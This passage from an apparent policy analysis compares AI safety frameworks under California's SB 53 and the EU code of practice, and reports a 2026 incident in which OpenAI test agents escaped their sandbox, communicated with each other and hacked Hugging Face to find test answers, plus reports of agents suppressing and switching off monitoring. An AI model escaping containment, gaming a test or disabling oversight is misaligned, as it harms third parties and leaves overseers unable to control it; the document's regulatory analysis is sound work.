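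In the section on risk analysis, OpenAI writes that it estimates risks "where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers". In the next section, on whether to accept the remaining risk, it writes without that qualification that "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". In the section on model reporting, it says it records its assessment results in a "Safety and Security Model Report", which it equates with SB 53's transparency report. It also says it publishes "details" in system cards or elsewhere when a model launches, but it never expressly promises to publish a risk tier.

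If OpenAI assigned tiers to the three models, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the results. A summary that omits the tier is hard to defend, because the tier is the clearest statement of the result. Putting the tiers in a report for European regulators would not be enough, since California requires publication on the company's website. If OpenAI did not assign tiers, it has to argue that assigning them was inappropriate or impracticable for all three models, and explain how it reviewed the tiers for each category without deciding which one applied.

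The complaint is weaker for harmful manipulation and cyberattacks. OpenAI has not defined any tiers for harmful manipulation, such as election interference, so it had none to assign. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include manipulation, but OpenAI covers it because the same document has to satisfy the European code. For cyberattacks, OpenAI published a rating of "critical" for GPT-6 Astra, the top level on its other scale. The third cyber tier describes much the same abilities as that level, so a reader could make a good guess at the missing tier.

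The complaint is strongest on loss of control. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for this risk, so readers can't translate a rating from one document to the other. OpenAI can reply that it calls the three loss-of-control tiers in its other document "exploratory", except for risks from AI that improves itself. But that is a reason to publish a tentative result with a warning, rather than no result.

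OpenAI did publish relevant evidence in the system card for GPT-6 Astra. It reported that Astra was significantly less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions. It also reported that it was investigating a trend that might affect how well people can monitor its models' reasoning. The comparison with Sol does not show whether Astra behaved well enough. To choose between the first two loss-of-control tiers, OpenAI would have had to say whether Astra could reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning.

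The count of three releases is also debatable. Under SB 53, giving outsiders a model mainly for help developing or evaluating it doesn't count as deploying it. If that was the main purpose of the June preview, OpenAI did not have to publish a transparency report for it.

Based on the published documents, the Midas Project has the better case on loss of control for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Its best argument is that OpenAI failed to summarise the results of an assessment, because that duty comes from SB 53 and doesn't contain OpenAI's qualification, "appropriate and practicable". But if OpenAI never made the assessment, there were no results to summarise, and the case would depend on what that qualification means. Only OpenAI knows whether it made the assessment. A New Yorker who finds no bias audit on an employer's website has the same difficulty, but in California an employee could tell the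 Attorney General.

### Rewriting the clause

The weakness of OpenAI's clause is that a missing tier can mean almost anything. OpenAI might have assigned one and kept it private, decided that a tier was inappropriate, or simply forgotten. A clearer version could read:

> Before we release a frontier model, we will assign it a separate tier for cyberattacks, CBRN risks and loss of control. We will publish all three tiers, with the test results behind them, in the system card on the day of release. If we cannot assign a tier, we will publish the reason and apply the safeguards for the highest tier we have not ruled out.

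This version leaves out harmful manipulation until OpenAI has defined tiers for it. It also keeps an exception for when assigning a tier is impracticable, since tests sometimes fail and some abilities are hard to measure. But OpenAI would have to disclose publicly that it was using the exception and apply stricter safeguards, so it would have little reason to use it for convenience.

Here is how the two versions answer the four questions for any framework:

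| Question | OpenAI's clause | Rewritten clause |
|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider predict what OpenAI will do? | No, it may or may not assign a tier | Yes, it will publish three tiers or explain any gap |
| Can the outsider judge whether that is enough? | No, because OpenAI doesn't define "appropriate" | Partly, by comparing the test results with the tier descriptions |
| Can the outsider tell whether OpenAI did it? | No, because a missing tier may be allowed | Yes for publication, but not for whether the tier is correct |
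| Does anything follow if OpenAI did not? | A penalty is possible, but the state must first show that a tier was appropriate and practicable | A penalty is possible, and the system card is the main evidence |

Under the rewritten clause, a reader could have identified a breach in a few minutes from the GPT-6 Astra system card, which has neither a loss-of-control tier nor a reason for omitting one. The reader would not have needed to know anything about OpenAI's internal process.

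The new clause would need a second list stating the safeguards for each tier. For loss of control, for example, OpenAI could promise not to run a tier 2 model inside the company with internet access unless someone who can stop it is on duty. If the clause lacked this list, OpenAI could publish every tier on time without changing its practices.

A precise rule can also be evaded if its scope is unclear. According to Gallagher, a week after xAI published its 50 per cent limit on dishonesty, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. The number made the problem easy to see, but xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. The rewritten clause tries to prevent this by covering every "frontier model", which SB 53 defines by the amount of computing power used in training. A company could still dispute that amount, but it couldn't exempt a model by citing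 its purpose.

OpenAI's lawyers would probably resist the new wording for the same reason that companies prefer broad risk warnings. SB 53 also does not reward a company for making its framework easier to check.

### One document or two

Anthropic had already separated its legal compliance document from its voluntary one. Gallagher calls Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework significantly thinner than its Responsible Scaling Policy, and says the framework defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. She writes that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because it is easy to comply with.

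Keeping two documents is defensible. A company may want to try a strict test that it isn't sure it can keep up, but may decide against it if every failure could lead to a lawsuit. OpenAI says that its Preparedness Framework is meant partly to advance the science of managing severe risks, and that it may define those risks differently from the law. With two documents, a company can therefore make promises that it would leave out of a single binding one. But the promises outsiders most want to enforce may then end up in the document that the law doesn't oblige the company to follow.

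SB 53 still partly covers the voluntary document, because its ban on misleading statements applies to anything a large developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. OpenAI could break the law if it wrote in its Preparedness Framework that it was running a safeguard when it knew it was not. But a promise the company made sincerely and later dropped would probably not be a false statement. Splitting the documents therefore weakens OpenAI's duty to keep its promises much more than its duty to be honest about them.

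The Google dispute that Gallagher describes concerned the company's main operating document, the Frontier Safety Framework. In it, Google promises to re-evaluate a model if an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that its existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then added that it had run further safety tests. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and the Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had already been running on that newer model.

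Google's clause is loosely worded, but a score that nearly tripled is a material increase by any ordinary reading, so outsiders had a definite promise to ask about. If a company uses one document both to run its tests and to comply with the law, a breach like this could carry a penalty. If it keeps a separate document for legal compliance, it may be able to break a promise in its operating document without breaching the legal one.

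### Penalties so far

As far as is publicly known, the Attorney General has not sought an SB 53 penalty over either complaint against OpenAI. In February his office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation, so its silence does not mean it has cleared the company.

Any penalty would be small for OpenAI. If each of the three releases counted as one violation, the maximum would be $3 million. If each missing tier counted separately, for the three categories that have tiers, the maximum would be:

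3 releases × 3 tiers × $1 million = $9 million

Gallagher puts OpenAI's value at $730 billion, so even the larger figure would be about 0.001% of that. A public finding that OpenAI had broken its safety framework might well worry the company more than the fine.

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack by its models. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of failing to follow its own internal policies, but the title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53.

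## The Hugging Face attack and California's suit against OpenAI

The attack behind California's lawsuit took place over a weekend in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran them as agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction. Some of the agents escaped the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, to look for the answers to the test.

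California says about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. There are no reports of injuries.

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face detected the attack and stopped it without OpenAI's help. It told the public on 16 July but did not know whose model was responsible, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) recounts. OpenAI came forward five days later. These dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its fullest account:

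| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent leaving messages for other agents, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload an internal service; OpenAI's security team responds, and testing later resumes |
| 10–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face reports the attack publicly |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity |
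| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full technical report |

According to the complaint by California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, OpenAI claims that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In OpenAI's timeline, its own alert came first. The order matters because the state accuses OpenAI of exaggerating how closely it watches its tests. But OpenAI's version doesn't help the company much, because the alert came eight days after the agents first broke into Hugging Face's systems and three days after Hugging Face had announced the attack. One of OpenAI's teams had also seen warning signs in May. OpenAI says the people who handled the July outage did not realise that the agents were communicating.

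OpenAI left those warning signs out of its first statements. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated". A week later it added seven bullet points, while Hugging Face published a detailed report (Fortune, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, 2026). In one bullet point, OpenAI explained that the model it had first called "pre-release" was a research prototype it had never meant to release. Under SB 53, a company publishes its risk assessment of a model when it releases the model, so outsiders might never have seen any document about this one.

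### Why OpenAI did not have to report it

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. Access to five datasets is far below the law's threshold for catastrophic harm.

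The statute also has a category that requires no injury. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It excludes deception that a test was designed to provoke. KQED reports that this exclusion covers the kind of test OpenAI was running. That is debatable, because OpenAI designed the test to make its models hack, not escape or deceive OpenAI. Still, the state said that the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

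The exception for tests is sensible. If companies had to report every time a model deceived them in a test for deception, they might stop running those tests. But this reasoning applies only while the model stays inside the test. Once agents have broken into another company, the public has the same interest in knowing about it whether the agents started in a test or a product.

Suppose agents from Tern, the invented company, escape during a test and copy a hospital's patient records. The hospital may have to disclose the breach under California's data-breach law, but SB 53 does not require Tern to disclose that its agents caused it. If the agents also switch off a machine and a patient is hurt, Tern must tell the state. Whether a patient is hurt may be a matter of luck, and the first case would have been a useful warning of the second. Mine owners must report an imminent danger order even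 if nobody has been hurt.

The threshold therefore works badly for rare but very large risks, because a company can keep near misses to itself. It also keeps the public from knowing what happened at other companies. When KQED published its article in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models had escaped from tests. Meta soon did too. The rest may have had no escapes, failed to notice them, or decided not to mention them. Even a report under SB 53 would not have told people which was true, because it goes to the state, not the public.

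State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered it a strong law. According to Pho, Wiener was saying by September that Governor Newsom should have signed the earlier, more demanding bill.

### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. It wanted developers to monitor these models for serious incidents and to strengthen their cybersecurity throughout development. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* says OpenAI was the first major AI company to call for changes to the law.

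OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That would cover the Hugging Face attack, but probably not a separate case OpenAI had disclosed on 20 July, in which a model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Hugging Face's chief executive had instead asked on 3 August for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. Monitoring would help a company discover an escape sooner, but outsiders would learn about it only if the company also had to report what it found.

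Some observers suspected that OpenAI also had a commercial motive. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports an argument by Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, that stricter rules could become a "moat" that protects established developers from smaller rivals. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a large company can bear such costs more easily. OpenAI had made the same point a year earlier, when it wanted fewer state rules: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

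This suspicion is reasonable, but it is a weak objection to the proposal. SB 53's main duties apply only to large developers, so California could add monitoring to those duties without affecting most start-ups. Kimura himself says the proposal could both help OpenAI and be necessary. Timing was a more immediate obstacle, because OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session.

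### What the state alleges

A coalition of fifteen states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Has to Answer to Alabama on Hugging Face Hack* reports that Alabama opened an investigation and issued a subpoena. Bonta announced his own investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on the 30th.

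On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it oversees, in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public about safety, violating California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The suit also alleges that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights a whole community shares. Bonta argues that any system connected to the internet could be at risk the next time OpenAI loses control of its agents.

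According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in environments strong enough to contain them. Bonta calls these assurances misleading and alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". He blames a culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety.

OpenAI's own timeline supports part of this. Agents that reached the internet in May were not under strict control, and constant oversight should have led to a response before the July attack. But the timeline doesn't show that OpenAI knew its assurances were false when it made them, or that customers relied on them. Bonta makes his factual allegations "based on information and belief", a standard legal phrase for claims a party believes but has not yet proved.

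Bonta writes in the complaint that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. The total probably combines cases of very different severity, from an agent visiting a forbidden website to one breaking into a company. Without descriptions of all the incidents, outsiders can't tell how many resemble the Hugging Face attack.

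Bonta says OpenAI has not given those descriptions even to him. He alleges that it refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knows of, and answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

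OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Anthropic and Meta did disclose similar escapes, but that is a better argument for suing more companies than for dropping this case. The suit is at an early stage, and no court has tested the allegations.

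### Where SB 53 fits in

Bonta has not brought a separate claim under SB 53, and he doesn't mention the law in the opening paragraphs of his complaint. SB 53 could still matter later, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices. A plaintiff can therefore use it to sue over a breach of another law, possibly including SB 53.

California has good reasons to rely on the older laws. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, and the safety document OpenAI wrote to comply with that law covers internal use of its models only "in some cases", so a breach would be hard to prove. SB 53 also lets the Attorney General collect fines, whereas in this suit he can ask for court orders, refunds and the surrender of profits.

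He is probably not suing for the fines. The penalty is up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation by both defendants, the total would be:

80 incidents × 2 defendants × $2,500 = $400,000

That is less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The court could reach a much larger total if it counted misled customers instead of incidents, but the orders and the lost profits are the greater threat to OpenAI.

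### Promises and admissions as evidence

In the opening pages of the complaint, Bonta mostly summarises OpenAI's safety assurances instead of quoting them. The clearest link to a published framework is in an AI-assisted news report, Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), which says Bonta accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the continuous, robust monitoring that its Preparedness Framework calls for.

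The Preparedness Framework is not the document OpenAI wrote for SB 53, but that matters less here because a deception claim can cover anything a company tells the public about its products. If OpenAI falsely said that it monitored its tests continuously, the claim could cover that statement in either document.

The tense of a statement may matter, though. Logs can show that "We monitor every test" is false, but not that "We will monitor future tests" was insincere. Breaking an internal policy is probably not deceptive in itself, but it matters when customers have heard about the policy and believe the company follows it.

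Bonta also uses what OpenAI published about its own failures, the kind of findings that outsiders want companies to publish. According to Boone, he cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. He also cites OpenAI research from a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

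A second lawsuit goes further in using companies' candour against them. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed four days before Bonta's, four nonprofits sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under the same law. The nonprofits rely heavily on the companies' own warnings, such as Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from shareholders, but the nonprofits use this one to argue that Anthropic knows its products are dangerous and sells them anyway.

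### Will companies promise less?

Suppose Tern's agents escape and nobody there notices for eight days. If Tern had written, "A member of staff watches every test and can stop it within ten minutes," the state could show that this was untrue. If it had written, "We take appropriate steps to monitor our tests," the state would first have to argue about what "appropriate" means. Tern's lawyers would therefore prefer the vaguer wording, as the lawyers who write risk factors already do.

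Companies might draw the same lesson about admissions. Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it until OpenAI came forward, and SB 53 did not require OpenAI to do so. A company in that position now has more reason to wait to see whether anyone traces the attack. Waiting is risky, because an investigator may find out anyway and present the silence as further evidence of deception. But a company that expects to escape detection might still wait.

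So far there is little evidence that lawsuits are the main reason companies promise less. Months before either suit, the Future of Life Institute found in its latest AI Safety Index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development, according to KQED. Anthropic said it retreated because of competition. OpenAI's next revision will be a better test, because The Next Web reported in August that the company was rewriting its safety rules in response to its agents' escapes. If the new rules describe monitoring less precisely than the old ones, legal caution would be a likely explanation.

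Vague wording would not protect a company completely. The nuisance claim is about the danger that OpenAI's testing creates, so it could succeed even if OpenAI had never promised anything. Large customers may also want specific assurances before they give agents access to their systems. And a company can defend itself against a deception claim by doing what it said it would do, which is what disclosure is supposed to achieve.

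Neither deception law nor SB 53 requires a company's safety promises to be good ones. The threat of a lawsuit discourages dishonesty, but the easiest way to stay honest is to promise very little. Unless the law also sets a minimum for what a framework must contain, suits like Bonta's will probably make companies' statements more accurate but less informative.

The suit could lead to stricter rules for OpenAI than anything in its framework. Bonta is asking the court to order the company to stop the practices he considers unlawful and to remove the danger. If he wins, the court could tell OpenAI how to contain and monitor its tests, and OpenAI would need the court's permission to change those rules.

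## Europe's code: full reports for the regulator, summaries for the public

California's Attorney General says his subpoenas to OpenAI produced little more than blog posts and redacted messages. Under the EU code of practice, an AI company sends the regulator its full safety framework and a detailed risk report on each model without waiting for a subpoena. The public may get only summaries of these documents.

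The regulator is the European Commission's AI Office. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, but it gives few details. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) provides those details in a forty-page chapter on safety and security. The Act presumes that a model carries severe risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53.

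Signing the code is voluntary. A signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, though following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of this. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had all signed by August 2025. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, leaving out the ones on transparency and copyright. The Commission's first list of signatories included no Chinese developer.

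### What companies send to the AI Office

A framework under the code covers all of a company's most capable models. It must include:

- the points at which the company will run quick tests during development, and why it chose them
- measurable risk tiers, and how the company uses them to decide whether a risk is acceptable
- an outline of the safeguards for each tier
- a forecast of when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far
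- whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to go ahead, and how
- who is responsible for managing the risks, and how the company will update the framework

At least once a year, the company must also assess whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed the framework, recording any breaches and the reasons for them. Anthropic's 2024 list of its own four lapses shows how informative such a record can be. But the code doesn't expressly require companies to publish this assessment or send it to the AI Office.

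A model report covers one model in much more depth. The company has to justify its conclusion that the model's risks are acceptable, and name the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must give all the relevant test results, explain how it got them, and describe its safeguards and their limits. It also has to supply at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Unlike a score alone, these examples may show an official whether a model failed a pathogen question because it didn't know the answer or because it refused to give it.

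| Document | When the AI Office gets it |
|---|---|
| Framework | Within five business days of the company's final approval, which must come at least two weeks before the model goes on the market |
| Model report | By the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts that the company is acting in good faith and has an interim report |
| Updated model report | Within five business days of approval, and at least every six months for the most capable models, with some exceptions |
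| First report of a serious incident | Two to 15 days after the company learns that its model was involved, depending on the harm |

The deadline for reporting a serious cyberattack is five days. The attack on Hugging Face would probably qualify, although California said it fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. But the European report, too, goes to the authorities, not the public.

### Deciding in advance what risk is acceptable

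The code's strictest requirements cover how a company decides that a risk is acceptable. For each of four main risks (CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation), the company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached, so the company has to write down its next limit before a model gets there.

The company must then leave a safety margin for tests that understate a model's abilities, for improvements after the test, and for safeguards that people find ways around. Suppose Tern, the invented company, measures its latest model at 1.4 times the search group's mark, below its threshold of 1.5. After past releases, users have found prompts that raised the result by about 10 per cent. With that margin, the result is:

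1.4 × 1.10 = 1.54

Tern would have to treat the model as having reached the threshold. SB 53 asks for much less on the same point:

| | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Measurable, with at least one the model has not reached | The company describes its own |
| Reasons | The company must justify how its tiers keep risk acceptable | Not required |
| Safety margin | Required, but the company chooses the size | Not required |
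| Release | Only if the company finds the risks acceptable | Depends on the company's framework |
| Who can read the rule | The AI Office in full, the public perhaps in summary | The public, apart from redactions |

Neither text sets a maximum level of risk, so a lax company could still choose a high one. The code also lets companies describe a risk with a word like "moderate" instead of a probability. The margin only has to be "appropriate", a word that weakens many company frameworks, but the code defines it as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing the risk, and the AI Office can disagree with a company about whether its margin meets that definition.

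A company that breaks a promise in its framework directly breaches SB 53. Signatories of the European code also commit to following their frameworks, but the Commission fines companies for breaching the AI Act. To fine a company over a broken promise, the Commission would probably have to show that breaking it left a risk the company had not properly assessed or reduced.

### When outsiders must test a model

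Signatories must have independent outsiders evaluate a model as part of the full assessment before release. A company can skip the outside evaluation if it can't find qualified evaluators after a proper search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, but the company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. It can also skip the outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process.

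Companies objected that this requirement went beyond the AI Act, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the American research institute CSIS. Bengio, who helped lead the drafting, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

The exception for similar models could become a loophole. To qualify, a model must score no higher than the earlier one on quick benchmarks, but a company can disregard small gains that don't materially increase the risk. Suppose Tern's outside evaluators test a model that scores 70 per cent. The next model scores 71 per cent, and Tern calls it similarly safe. Once that model has gone through the rest of the assessment and the AI Office has its report, Tern can use it as the reference for a model that scores 72 per cent. After ten steps, Tern would have a model that scores 80 per cent and no new outside evaluation. The AI Office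 could object, because Tern has to justify each comparison in its report. The public might not notice, because the exception also lets Tern skip publishing a summary.

### The Commission's powers

The Act's duties for these models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, restrict the model on the European market or withdraw it, and fine its developer. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the procedural rules, which took effect on 10 August. They cover how companies must give access to a model, how the Commission appoints independent experts, and how a company can see the file and answer preliminary findings before any fine.

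The maximum fine is:

the larger of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover

If Tern had a turnover of €2 billion, the Commission could fine it €60 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. The Commission can also fine a company for giving incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information, so a company takes a risk if it replies with material that is already public.

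Staffing may limit the AI Office more than the law does. About 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety shortly before the powers began, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting had recommended 100 staff for the safety unit. They expected the chapter to apply to 5 to 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the computing threshold within a few years. The Federal Reserve assigned more people to eleven living wills than the whole AI Office employs.

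### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first requests for information went to developers of the most advanced models around the world. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, described the requests to its scientific panel on 9 October, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission asked about outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. It had called the panel meeting specially to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models.

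OpenAI and Anthropic both reportedly received requests about the Hugging Face attack and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. The companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office reportedly judged the documents insufficient.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission had asked for more detail on the breaches and whether they affected organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced an investigation.

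Google may face similar questions. In September, it disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed three real companies' systems during a security test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

### Does the Act cover testing?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this puts the incidents outside the Commission's authority, because they happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

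The Commission's guidelines support that second view. METR quotes them in footnotes to its template framework as stating that a model's lifecycle begins when its main training run starts, and that developers must assess severe risks continuously throughout that lifecycle. On this reading, a company that sells a model was already responsible for its risks before release.

The argument is harder to apply to a model that the company never intends to sell. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was a research prototype of this kind, but OpenAI was testing several models, and the answer could differ between them. The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose. Agents that escaped onto the internet were acting in the real world, but nobody intended them to attack Hugging Face.

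The Commission therefore has a stronger case over models that were already on sale or went on sale later. Even for those models, OpenAI could argue that the attack came in July, before the enforcement powers began. If the lawyers are right about the exemption, a company could keep its most dangerous model outside the Act by using it only for research.

### The dispute over confidentiality

Companies and security experts argue that publishing the full reports would help attackers and rivals. For some of the contents, they are clearly right:

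| In the model report | What publication could do |
|---|---|
| Sample answers from weapons tests | Give an attacker usable instructions |
| Known limits of the safeguards | Show attackers where to try |
| Development plans for the next six months | Help rivals |
| The risk tier the model has reached | Little harm, and it would let outsiders check the company's promises |
| Conditions under which the case for release would fail | Usually little harm, and it would tell outsiders what to watch for |

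Confidentiality may also make companies more candid. California's lawsuit uses OpenAI's published research against it, so a company may describe a weakness more fully to a regulator that has to keep the report private.

Critics reply that a summary leaves outsiders with nothing to check. The Open Data Institute's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* discusses the code's separate transparency chapter and argues that transparency should be meaningful and not create "a false sense of security". It also warns that the final round of drafting may have weakened the code, because the Commission concentrated on the companies that make the models. The public parts of living wills support the critics, since banks used them to give assurances that regulators later rejected. If the AI Office is too lenient, outsiders will have little way of knowing, and even the scientists on its advisory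 panel have signed confidentiality declarations.

The critics' objection is strongest against the code's publication rules. A company has to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce severe risks, and the company itself initially decides what is necessary. It can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. Unlike California, the code does not make companies explain what kind of information they removed. It also sets no deadline for publication, so a summary could appear months after the model.

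The public can learn more than the summaries contain without seeing the full reports. Under the code, outside evaluators who get access to a released model can publish their findings, and the company normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. A company could also publish its tiers and test scores while keeping the sample answers private.

### What the public summaries contain

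Little evidence exists yet on the quality of the summaries, partly because only the AI Office can compare them with the full documents. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared companies' existing public documents with the code's measures and, according to CSIS, found a great deal of alignment. The Future of Life Institute (2025) later compared several companies' published frameworks with the code. Both comparisons predate enforcement and cover voluntary frameworks, not the summaries.

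OpenAI's summary, which doubles as its California framework, is a useful example:

| The full framework must contain | What the public summary contains |
|---|---|
| Tiers for all four main risks | No tiers for harmful manipulation |
| Safeguards for each tier | General safeguards, not matched to tiers |
| A forecast of when models will reach higher tiers | None |
| When quick tests will happen, and why | Examples of when they "may" happen, with no reasons for choosing them |
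| Who is responsible | The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversees the risks for EU purposes |

The missing items may be in the version OpenAI sent to the AI Office. Readers of the summary can't tell whether OpenAI left them out to save space, to protect secrets or because it hadn't written them. The forecast would be especially useful to governments and to companies that may have to defend themselves against more capable models, and a rough date would reveal little to an attacker.

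The summary also describes one duty more loosely than the code does. The code calls for an updated model report every six months unless the model's abilities, tendencies and means of acting are unchanged, or another exception applies. OpenAI writes that it will "determine whether to update" the report every six months, and that it won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not "materially changed". If a model became more inclined to deceive people but no more capable, the code would normally require an updated report after six months, while OpenAI's wording would require one only if the change also undermined the company's case that the model's risks were acceptable.

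## Outside evaluators: checking what the documents say

Only someone who has seen the full document can tell whether it supports the public summary. AI companies have begun to give a few outside evaluators that access. But the companies choose the evaluators and sometimes pay them, just as employers choose and pay the auditors of hiring tools in New York. The best evidence of how this arrangement affects auditors' findings comes from factories in India.

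### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year and reports to the state regulator. Auditors had to requalify every two years and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports, and a plant that filed no audit could lose its water and electricity. But plants typically paid less for an audit than the measurements cost to take, which suggests that auditors often didn't take all of them.

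Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that needed this kind of audit. They randomly picked half of the plants in each region for a two-year programme with four parts:

- Each plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
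- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee that covered the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent agency made surprise visits to repeat a random sample of the readings. Auditors knew that the chance of a repeat was 20 per cent.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate these repeat readings showed them to be.

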